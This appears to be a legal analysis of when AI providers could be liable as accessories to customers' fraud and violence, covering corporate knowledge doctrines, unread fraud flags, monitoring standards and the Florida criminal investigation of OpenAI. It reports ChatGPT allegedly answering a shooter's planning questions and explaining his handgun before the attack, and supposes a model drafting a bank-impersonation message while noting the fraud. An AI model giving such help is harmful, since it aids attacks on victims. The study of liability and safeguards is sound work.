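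The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers, so the bank looks guilty without any guilty employee. But the appeal judges cited testimony that one of those tellers, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once decided not to file because he was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues think the decision really rests on her state of mind. This is only partly convincing, because the judges also said that the staff's failure to ask about the odd transactions could amount to flagrant indifference to the law.

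The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, refused to pool employees' knowledge in a civil fraud case. The contractor SAIC had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials, and had certified that it had no conflicts of interest while it worked with companies involved in that business. The trial judge told the jury to combine what the employees knew into one "collective pool of information". The appeals court vacated the fraud verdict because it thought this instruction would punish negligence as fraud. It said a jury could find that SAIC had knowingly made false claims even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicts, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find the conflicts.

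But they accepted that the jury could have found SAIC liable based on what individual employees knew. The trial judge had said that the employee who knew need not be the one who submitted the claims. Victims in Case C could use that point, since the investigator who knows about the fraud doesn't run the service.

Even courts that combine employees' knowledge to decide what a company knew have generally refused to combine their intent. In 2015 a federal judge in California let prosecutors proceed with charges that the utility PG&E had wilfully broken pipeline safety rules, although they had told the grand jury to consider all its employees' actions together. At trial, however, the jury could find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. Nyquist and colleagues add that the precedents behind the 2015 ruling involved companies that had deliberately disregarded a specific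 regulatory duty. Most AI providers have no comparable duty to report or stop a customer's fraud.

Pooling employees' knowledge is therefore useless to a prosecutor who must prove purpose. It might help where knowledge is enough, but federal prosecutors are losing interest in it. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) reports that Matthew Galeotti ruled out "collective knowledge theories" in foreign bribery cases. His later remarks suggested that prosecutors would move away from these theories in other cases too. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could reverse it.

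The D.C. Circuit has the better argument when employees merely failed to communicate. The billing clerk, support agent and engineer together knew enough for the company to have discovered the fraud, which is a good reason to call the company careless, but nobody there had discovered it.

### Notices from outside

A police letter that names an account and encloses scam messages sent from it can give a company specific knowledge as soon as a responsible employee reads and believes it. An anonymous complaint that "your chatbot helps crooks" adds almost nothing to what the provider in Case A already knows. Most notices fall in between, because the sender may be mistaken or malicious. The notices in *Cox* identified an internet connection but not the person using it.

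Courts have also had to decide what a company must do when it has a general suspicion of wrongdoing by its customers. The jeweller Tiffany complained that many of the "Tiffany" goods on eBay were counterfeit. In 2010 the Second Circuit held that eBay's general awareness of this did not make it liable for trademark infringement, and noted that eBay removed listings that Tiffany reported. But the court added that a company with reason to suspect infringement may not avoid learning about particular sales "by looking the other way".

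If a company receives a letter and nobody opens it, the company may still have received valid legal notice, which can start a deadline or satisfy a contract. But receiving notice doesn't mean the company knows what the letter contains. A criminal court would want to know why nobody opened it.

### The flag nobody has read

In Case B, an automated system has flagged an account for possible fraud, and no employee has looked at it. The flag can be evidence, but the ordinary rules of attribution don't count it as the company's knowledge, because they start with a person who knows something.

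Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's risk scores and logs can establish its developer's constructive knowledge. They cite product liability cases in which judges used manufacturers' own safety studies to show which dangers the companies could foresee, and a 1932 case in which Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that would have picked up storm warnings. They think a developer that ignores its own system's warnings is in a weaker position than the tugboat owners, who had no radios to receive any.

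That is a strong argument for negligence, but it doesn't prove actual knowledge. The people who wrote the manufacturers' safety studies knew what was in them, whereas a flag can appear without anyone learning about it. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that a developer should answer for risks reflected in its training data. This goes too far, because a model trained on much of the internet has processed accounts of nearly every known crime, and its developer would therefore have constructive knowledge of nearly every risk.

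Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, goes further and would sometimes treat the output of an automated check as actual knowledge. In one example, a medical device company's software detects a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted level. Perrier says the company now knows about a possible defect, provided that it has properly tested the software. The proposal gives each way of establishing a fact a score between 0 and 1:

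score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + t/τ)

Here *t* is the check's expected duration and τ is a reference time suited to the context. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a check whose score passes a high threshold. It may have constructive knowledge if it could have run a good enough check but didn't.

The formula is sensible for constructive knowledge, since a company has less excuse for missing something it could have found in a second. It works badly for actual knowledge, because a company that has found something out knows it, however long the check took. A check that takes exactly the reference time can't score more than 0.5, even if it is never wrong. Unless a court chose a very long reference time, a team that spent three weeks confirming a fraud might not count as knowing about it.

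Perrier builds on the theory of the extended mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, applies this theory to companies in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). The law attributes employees' guilt to their company, and he worries that companies will become harder to hold liable as software replaces those employees. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes his proposed answer, that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is on their servers.

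The comparison with Otto suggests that most unread flags should not count as knowledge. Otto trusts his notebook and acts on it without checking, whereas a flag is meant to prompt a fraud team to check the account. But suppose the company automatically refuses refunds to flagged accounts, with no human review, while continuing to sell them the model's help. If a victim sued and the company disclaimed the flag, it would be disclaiming information it had relied on to save money. A court would have good reason to treat the flag as knowledge, though this would be a new step in the law.

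### When the model describes the user's aim

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model asked to draft a customer's message might write "the user seems to be impersonating a bank" in its reasoning, and then write the message anyway. That sentence is more specific than most flags, and the same system both identified the likely fraud and helped with it. If an employee had written the sentence and then the message, the company would have serious trouble denying knowledge.

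No settled rule treats a model's reasoning in the same way. The nearest precedents concern simpler software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault caused trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The losing side argued that the other party knew about the mistake, which could have made the trades void. Because no human had made the trades, Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer had known. It stressed that his program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. An AI company's engineers could truthfully say that they knew nothing, when they trained the model, about a customer who signed up a year later.

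There are good reasons not to treat every sentence of a model's reasoning as corporate knowledge. Perrier notes that it is often unclear whether such reasoning contributes to a model's decisions. A model may also describe a novelist's fictional fraud as if it were real. And chance affects what a language model writes, as Henderson and colleagues point out, so the same request might produce a suspicion one time and not the next, and a company's knowledge would depend partly on luck.

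The situation is different if the company has a model do the investigator's job of reviewing flags, deciding which accounts are fraudulent and closing them. Suppose the model classifies an account as fraudulent, but a setting chosen by the sales department keeps large customers' accounts open. If that classification doesn't count as the company's knowledge, the company could avoid Case C by replacing its investigator with software. The law should attribute a model's conclusions to the company when the company has delegated the decision to the model, but not everything the model outputs along the way. Existing law may also apply to the company because of what the people who chose the setting believed.

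### Choosing not to know

The *Global-Tech* test requires both a belief that a fact is highly probable and a deliberate effort not to learn it. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, shows that withholding information can count as such an effort. The most telling evidence against Pentalpha was that it didn't tell its own patent lawyer it had copied a rival's deep fryer. The Court could think of no reason for this except to create plausible deniability. So if an AI company's investigator strongly suspects a customer of fraud and deliberately keeps the evidence from the lawyer reviewing the account, a court could treat that as a deliberate effort not to learn of the fraud.

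Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that a person who thinks a fact highly probable but still concludes that it is false doesn't know it. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, since people may have different reasons for staying ignorant. Motive isn't part of the majority's test, but Pentalpha's lack of an innocent one clearly helped to convince the majority. An AI company with a real privacy reason for not reading conversations would have better evidence in its favour than Pentalpha had.

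Applied to AI companies, the test produces these results:

- **Not logging:** A company that keeps no conversations for any customer, because hospitals and banks asked for this, is not blinding itself to a particular fraud. A manager who switches off the logs for one account after hearing that it is probably a scam may well be.
- **Not reading:** A backlog of flags caused by a shortage of staff is at most negligence or recklessness. An instruction to skip all fraud flags on the most profitable accounts is a deliberate act, although a plaintiff would still have to prove that whoever gave it believed a particular fraud was highly probable.
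- **Not investigating:** An employee who follows up a weak suspicion and finds nothing is safe. One who finds the scam script, expects the next file to name its victims, and closes the case so as not to see it is much closer to Pentalpha.

The person's belief must also be specific enough. The provider in Case A correctly believes that some of its customers are committing fraud, but it has no strong belief that any particular one is.

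### Warning signs in the export rules

American export rules define knowledge more broadly, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts it knew, or from its wilful avoidance of facts. Avoidance is therefore only one way to prove awareness, rather than a separate requirement as it is under *Global-Tech*.

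Commerce Department guidance lists warning signs, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers or a customer who refuses routine installation. An exporter who notices a warning sign must look into it before shipping, and ignoring it can later serve as evidence of knowledge. If there are no warning signs, the exporter generally needn't check what the customer says. The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by having sales staff discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product.

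If the provider in Case B had read the flag, thought the account was probably fraudulent and done nothing, it would come close to satisfying this definition. Under *Global-Tech*, it could argue that doing nothing wasn't an active effort to avoid the truth. If nobody had read the flag, even the export definition would be hard to satisfy, because it requires someone to be aware of the probability of fraud. A policy of never opening flags would still look like a deliberate effort to avoid knowing.

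The export rules can apply to some AI services. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that supplying computing power to train a model could require a licence if the supplier knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries, including China. However, most chatbot conversations aren't exports, and the rules don't make companies accessories to fraud. The rules' definition of knowledge is useful mainly as evidence that businesses can work with a standard below practical certainty. But exporters handle far fewer transactions than a chatbot does, and can stop to ask about each one.

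### The danger of looking

If knowledge creates liability, a company takes a risk by investigating. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, which concerns corporate crime, Diamantis argues that respondeat superior discourages companies from letting employees learn too much. He says that pooling knowledge reverses this incentive, but calls it a "ham-handed" solution. A provider that investigates flagged accounts may turn Case B into Case C unless it acts on what it finds.

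Two New York cases about early online services show how a court can make this worse. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a newsletter on CompuServe's journalism forum had called a rival publication a "start-up scam". Another company ran the forum, and CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it appeared. A federal judge compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand, which is liable for defamation only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statement. The judge ruled for CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know.

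Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive language, and volunteers who could delete messages. In 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy said it couldn't manually review the 60,000 messages it received each day. But in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state judge ruled that its editorial control made it a publisher, like a newspaper, and so potentially liable whether or not it knew about the message.

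Prodigy was worse off because it had tried to screen messages, even though nobody there had seen this one. Congress reversed this result in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that carry or remove other people's content. It is doubtful whether that protection covers text written by a provider's own model. Because Congress acted within a year, there was little time to see whether other services would stop moderating, so the two cases are better evidence of the incentive not to moderate than of its effect.

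AI companies face a version of Prodigy's problem in copyright law. The law firm Akerman advises that an AI company's ability to monitor logs, detect misuse and suspend users may help show the control required for vicarious liability, which doesn't depend on knowledge. Akerman still recommends monitoring, which is sensible because a company that doesn't monitor will have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care.

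### The European answer

The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to protect companies that look for illegal content without excusing those that find it and do nothing. Article 6 shields a hosting service from liability for illegal content stored at a user's request if the service doesn't actually know about the content. When someone claims damages, the service must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps the protection only if it promptly removes the content or blocks access to it.

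Article 7 adds that a service doesn't lose this protection merely because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with care. This is the opposite of the reasoning in *Stratton Oakmont*. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on services to monitor everything or search for illegal activity.

But even under article 7, if a moderator finds an illegal post, the service knows about it and must act. So a company that fears what it will find still has some reason not to look, though less than Prodigy had. The rule works best for the companies worth protecting, those willing to act on what they find.

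It is unclear whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided. A customer's uploaded files and saved prompts seem to fit, but a phishing email that the model writes comes from the provider's system. A court might therefore shield a provider from liability for storing a fraudster's list of victims but not for generating the phishing emails. Even where article 6 doesn't protect the provider, a victim would need a national law that makes it liable.

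### What wilful blindness leaves open

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a company counts as knowing about a customer's wrongdoing if somebody there strongly suspects it and takes steps to avoid confirming it. The company therefore has much less to gain by stopping an investigation just before it succeeds. A company that never starts one is much safer, because nobody there forms the belief that *Global-Tech* requires. A lawyer who cared only about complicity might therefore advise a new AI company not to build a fraud team.

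Some laws narrow this gap by accepting a lower mental state. The statute in the SAIC case covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. The D.C. Circuit said that a plaintiff might prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard by showing that a contractor's structure had prevented it from learning the truth. Under a similar rule, victims of a fraud could argue that an AI company's structure kept flags from reaching anyone who could close an account. If the law requires actual knowledge or wilful blindness, they would need evidence that somebody chose that structure to avoid finding out.

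## What monitoring each standard would require

Large AI companies monitor their customers, even though what they learn can expose them to liability, because of child protection laws, concern for their reputations and not wanting to help anyone commit murder. But the legal standard for accessories affects how much monitoring they need. A purpose test requires hardly any, since a company is safe as long as it doesn't want its customers' frauds to succeed. If a company is instead liable for whatever a competent rival would have noticed, it has to look for frauds, and most of the customers it suspects will probably be innocent.

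### From identity check to police report

A provider can start by finding out who its customers are. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot, Claude, to verify their identity, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

Software then scans what customers write and upload. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several tools, including classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise a type of content, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. To save money, a provider can run a cheap classifier on everything and a better one only on what the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One version sent about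 10% of traffic to the second classifier.

A single message often seems harmless, so OpenAI also looks for patterns across a user's conversations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to write social media posts for invented people and to polish their internal work reports, which covered how to keep the operation secure. The work reports were much harder to explain innocently than the posts, since almost anyone might ask for help with a post.

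When software flags an account, OpenAI's reviewers read the conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or investigate further. OpenAI can also restrict users without banning them. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it trained that model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Some investigations begin with an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a Cambodian group running investment and romance scams.

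After a ban, OpenAI closes the user's other accounts and tries to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't named a target or a time.

In judging whether a provider is an accessory, banning a customer matters more than reporting them to the police because the ban ends the provider's help. A provider can ban a customer without reporting them, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge suspect eight months before the shooting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI later discovered that she had used a second account.

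### The published figures

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The totals cover every kind of violation, including breaches of the terms of service and use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so they are very weak evidence of how many customers were committing crimes.

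Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and less than 0.4% of the bans, but neither figure measures how often Anthropic bans users wrongly. Many wrongly banned people may have opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing, and someone who runs a thousand fake accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban.

OpenAI's most recent figure is more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat and no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing particular numbers.

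The known cases vary in strength. Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and the man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. In Brazil, a farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he had allegedly discussed killing his son. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and, Rijo reports, complains that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies would also matter in a case against OpenAI, because they would show whether ChatGPT had helped him.

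Child protection produces far more reports. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, according to its *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic sent 15,079. The law requires companies to report child abuse material but not to search for it. These companies search anyway, which suggests that fear of learning too much doesn't always deter them.

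Searching for known images is easier because hash matching is accurate and takes little computation. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from this method. Fraud has no equivalent, because a newly generated phishing email won't match anything in a database. A provider looking for fraud has to rely mostly on classifiers, which estimate whether content is fraudulent.

Few investigations of organised groups have been published. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counted just over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

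Cunningham and colleagues' classifier system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. These rates include correct flags as well as mistakes, cover only a few kinds of weapon, and are measured per exchange, not per customer. If flags fell at random at the 0.05% rate, a customer who had 1,000 exchanges with Claude would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. Flags probably cluster on certain users, but even a tiny rate per exchange can affect many accounts.

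Even the definition of a mistake can vary. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a detector for malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The detector's false-positive rate for the same run was 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on how its decisions were counted. It also sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer, which would be unworkable for a popular chatbot. A judge who hears that a provider's classifier is 98% accurate should ask how many decisions it referred to human reviewers.

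### How much a flag proves

None of these figures gives the chance that a flagged customer is guilty. That depends on what share of customers are criminals, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to criminals. Its classifier catches 95% of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 criminal accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones:

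chance of guilt after a flag = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

The classifier wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand, but so many accounts are innocent that they make up most of those flagged.

Human reviewers now read all the flagged accounts. They confirm 90% of the guilty ones, or about 86, and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones, or about 10:

chance of guilt after review = 86 ÷ (86 + 10) ≈ 90%

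About 14 of the 100 criminals keep their accounts, because the classifier missed them or a reviewer cleared them.

The results change a great deal if crime is rarer or more common and everything else stays the same:

| Criminal accounts per million | Chance of guilt after a flag | Chance of guilt after review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 46% |
| 100 | 9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

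Courts don't define mental states as percentages, so any comparison is rough. A provider that reads a flag and knows it has a 9% chance of being right doesn't believe that fraud is highly probable. It could still be reckless if 9% counts as a substantial risk, which depends on the crime. A 9% chance that a customer is planning a bombing calls for immediate review, but if the suspected offense is cheating on a free trial, the provider can delay the review or skip it.

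A 90% chance is a high probability but probably not practical certainty, since one confirmed account in ten is innocent. At these error rates, a reviewer's confirmation in Case C might not amount to knowledge in the strictest sense. It would usually be enough under the *Model Penal Code*'s looser definition, but not by itself under *Global-Tech*. At 99%, the provider comes close to practical certainty.

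However, 90% is only an average. One reviewer may have found a spreadsheet listing victims and the money taken from each, while another may have been unsure about some odd emails. A court would look at the evidence about the particular account.

The example also assumes that reviewers and software make different mistakes. Both might mistake a novelist's realistic scam letter for a real one. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 10% of the innocent accounts instead of 1%, the chance of guilt after review would fall from 90% to 46%. Two independent flags would raise the chance of guilt to about 99% without human review. But when a security tester's account sets off the classifier twice, the second flag probably has the same innocent cause as the first.

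Checking 1,095 flagged accounts at ten minutes each takes about 180 hours. A service with a billion accounts that repeated this review every month would need roughly 1,200 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up.

### What each standard demands

The duties accumulate as the standard becomes less demanding for prosecutors and victims:

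| Standard | What the provider needs to do | What it can leave alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Avoid marketing, sales incentives and designs meant to help wrongdoers | Flags, and usually even confirmed cases that it does nothing to encourage |
| Knowledge | Also stop helping accounts that it has confirmed as criminal | Unread flags and weak suspicions |
| Wilful blindness | Also follow up strong signs about a particular account | The general fact that some customers are criminals |
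| Recklessness | Also review known risks that are too serious to ignore | Small risks, and risks that nobody noticed |
| Constructive knowledge | Also search for wrongdoing as a reasonable provider would | Whatever a reasonable search would have missed |

Under a purpose test, a provider would benefit most from monitoring its own staff. A lawyer should read the advertisements, which would catch the provider in Case E, and check that nobody earns a bonus for selling more to an account that the fraud team has reported. The provider might still want a fraud team, because the team's work would help show that the company opposes fraud. It would also have reason to act on what the team finds, because *Lauria* suggested that courts might infer purpose from knowledge when the crime is serious.

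A knowledge test requires a provider to get the investigator's findings quickly to somebody who can act on them. Stricter refusals might be enough if they reliably stopped the model from helping with the fraud, and they would let a customer who also runs a real business from the account keep using it. Sometimes the police may want an account left open while they collect evidence. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit has long advised banks to get such requests in writing, and an AI company would be wise to do the same.

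Wilful blindness adds a duty that mostly begins once a person has started looking. In the example, a customer flagged once still has a 91% chance of being innocent, so an employee who reads the flag and moves on hasn't ignored a high probability of wrongdoing. Once an investigator is fairly sure of a fraud, the provider should let him finish investigating. But if criminals are common among a product's users, as in the bottom row of the base-rate table, a single flag that somebody has read may be a strong enough sign of wrongdoing.

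Under a recklessness test, the provider has to sort flags by how bad the crime would be as well as how likely it is. It could reasonably leave flags for minor fraud in a queue while reading every flag about a planned attack.

Constructive knowledge is a much more demanding standard because a provider can be responsible for crimes that none of its staff suspected. Whether an unread flag counts as knowledge matters little under this standard, since a reasonable provider would presumably have read it. Courts would have to decide how thoroughly a provider should search, and industry practice might not settle the question. In 1932, for example, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios even though most of their competitors had none.

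Judges would also see these cases in hindsight, with a victim in court and evidence of the account the provider missed. Suppose a provider responded by making its classifier more sensitive, so that it caught 99% of criminal accounts but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would flag 4 more criminals and 9,000 more innocent customers, and the chance that a flagged customer was guilty would fall from 9% to 1%. A jury that heard only about one of those four criminals might think the change was obviously worth making. In the European Union, governments can't impose a general duty on hosting services to monitor.

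### Privacy, wrongful bans and caution

In the original example, employees read the conversations of about 1,000 innocent people to find 95 criminals. Some of those conversations will be about illnesses, marriages or debts. That intrusion is easier to justify when the aim is to detect murder than when it is to detect petty fraud.

A company whose staff already read chats for other reasons would struggle to argue in court that privacy kept it from reviewing a chat flagged for fraud, though it could still object to reading far more chats. The journalist Joseph Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'* to report that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts included sensitive personal information.

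Monitoring also gives providers a reason to keep data for longer. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days may miss a fraud that develops over six months. But other people can ask for the logs a provider keeps. In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' data and 620 for other information. OpenAI's policy for such requests also allows it to disclose data without legal process if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

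Private litigants also want the logs. News organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted its users' chat logs as evidence, and in 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, although the users had done nothing to cause the dispute.

Even monitoring for a good cause can lead to serious wrongful bans. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google flagged the picture, reported him and closed his account, and he lost his email and years of family photographs. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. Losing access to a chatbot usually does less harm, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that users banned for violating its usage policy can still export their data. But a small company that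 has built its product on a model could lose its whole business.

A provider that leaves a criminal's account open might have to pay the victim, but its contract may let it close an innocent customer's account at little cost. A strict liability standard would therefore encourage providers to ban anyone they were unsure about, unless those customers had a good right of appeal.

Mistaken police reports are worse still. Futurism asked how OpenAI would protect people from "swatters", who could provoke an armed police raid on someone by impersonating them and typing threats to ChatGPT. This risk is a strong reason to have people review a case before it is referred to the police, and to have them tell the police how confident they are.

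The least visible harm of monitoring is that it deters people from asking legitimate questions. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism, which people had every right to read, fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the American government in 2013. A chatbot user who expects somebody to read her conversation might avoid asking which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, though the answer would make her safer. This effect is hard to measure, so it is easy to leave out when deciding how much monitoring is reasonable.

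### Where monitoring stops

Under the zero-retention system that OpenAI has previewed, employees can't read even flagged content. That would rule out the human review that raises the probability of fraud in the example from 9% to 90%. At 9%, the provider couldn't be said to know about the fraud or to think it highly probable. A court applying a constructive knowledge test could ask whether the provider should have agreed to zero-retention terms at all. The answer is surely yes for a hospital, but less clear for a customer whose account keeps producing severe alerts. In that case, OpenAI's right to withdraw the terms would matter.

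Resale creates a similar gap, because the maker of the model behind a bank's chatbot may not know which user sent a suspicious request. Under a knowledge test, it would make sense for the maker to alert the bank, which can close that user's account, before considering cutting off the bank itself. If the bank did nothing, the maker would know it was still helping someone commit a crime, even if it didn't know who.

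Some wrongdoers use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI had earlier found an influence operation, probably Russian, using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Each provider might see only work that looks lawful, so none would know about the whole scheme, however carefully it monitored its own service.

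Sharing information would help, as WhatsApp's tip to OpenAI did, but it also gives the recipient specific warnings that could later be used against it. A 2001 American law lets banks share suspicions about money laundering or terrorism without being liable for doing so. AI companies might share more if they had similar protection, though an innocent customer could then lose his accounts with every provider because of one provider's mistake.

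If a developer releases a model's weights, a knowledge test would depend mainly on what the developer knew at the time of release. A constructive knowledge test would require the developer to check for risks of misuse before release, when it can still test what the model will do and decide not to publish it.

### Knowing the customer

Banks offer a model for stricter identity checks. American banks must verify who their customers are, and must report certain transactions if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a crime is involved. The law protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report. "Reason to suspect" is close to constructive knowledge, but it triggers a duty to report. A bank that misses a suspicious transfer doesn't automatically become the criminal's accomplice.

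Proposals for identity checks in AI have concentrated on the companies that sell computing power. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer rules for them in 2023. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Few customers buy enough computing power to train such a model, so checks on them affect few people. Extending identity checks to every chatbot would mean collecting documents from all users, including people who only want help with homework.

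An identity check makes it harder for a banned customer to return and gives reviewers some context. A request to test a hospital's computers for weaknesses looks less suspicious if the hospital's own security contractor sent it. But the check doesn't reveal what a customer is doing, and a fraudster may have a valid passport.

Tiered access applies stricter checks only to people who want the most dangerous capabilities. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would first give the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers, then extend access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everybody else would get a more limited version.

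This approach makes monitoring more informative and less intrusive. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a powerful hacking tool and 100 of them are criminals. If the provider admitted them all, the classifier from the earlier example would flag 95 criminals and about 10 innocent users, so about 90% of flagged users would be criminals. If vetting first kept out 90 of the criminals, that share would fall to about 49%, still far above the 9% for the general service. Reviewers would have about 20 flagged accounts to read, compared with more than a thousand on the general service.

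Vetting also adds to what the provider knows. If a customer's application contained clear warnings and the provider approved it anyway, the provider could hardly claim to be a distant supplier of a neutral service. In Case D an identity check would not be enough, because the agency's identity is already well known. The provider needs to find out which unit will use the model and for what, and to secure the right to inspect that use and withdraw the model if the unit turns out to be choosing people for torture.

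## How the standards have been applied to AI companies

The best-known attempt to treat an AI company as an accomplice to murder began in Florida in April 2026. Florida prosecutors have plenty of evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but the state has published very little about what anyone at the company knew. In the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada, employees reportedly knew about a dangerous user, and the main complaint is that they kept quiet.

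### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder. A year later, after reading his conversations with ChatGPT, they opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

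The office said that under Florida law anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. That summary leaves out the mental element. Florida's standard jury instruction requires the helper to have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", which is close to a purpose test.

Florida gave more detail about the conversations in a civil suit against OpenAI. Its *Complaint* (2026), which draws partly on a suit by a victim's widow, alleges that Ikner asked how many deaths would bring a school shooting national attention and when the student union was busiest. Less than a day before the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. Minutes before the attack, ChatGPT allegedly explained how to operate his handgun.

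A jury might well conclude that a friend who had answered all those questions knew the killings were coming. To find him an accomplice, it would also have to find that he intended them to happen. A librarian who answered the same questions over several weeks and suspected nothing would not be an accomplice. Uthmeier therefore assumes the hardest part of the case, the state of mind behind the answers.

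Charging the company makes this harder. The law usually attributes guilt to a company through a person who works there, and Florida's account of the shooting doesn't mention any employee who had seen Ikner's chats. If nobody had, OpenAI's position was much like that of the provider in Case A, which knows only that some customers do wrong. An unread flag on the account would put OpenAI in Case B instead, but neither case would meet the Florida instruction.

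The prosecutors' subpoena suggests that they are still working out which people at OpenAI to investigate. They demanded the company's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes to the police, from March 2024 to April 2026. They also asked for organisation charts and staff lists for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These records could show who was responsible for safety and what rules they worked under. To prove knowledge, prosecutors would need something more specific, such as a flag on Ikner's account and a record of who opened it.

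OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT gave factual responses with information available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and didn't encourage illegal activity (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She added that the company had shared information with the police on its own initiative.

The point about encouragement is relevant to intent. The point about public sources is weaker, because someone can be an accessory even if the help they gave was easy to find elsewhere. Anyone can buy bolt cutters, but a dealer who sells them to a man he knows is a burglar has still helped him. OpenAI's best defence is that nobody at the company knew of the customer's wrongdoing.

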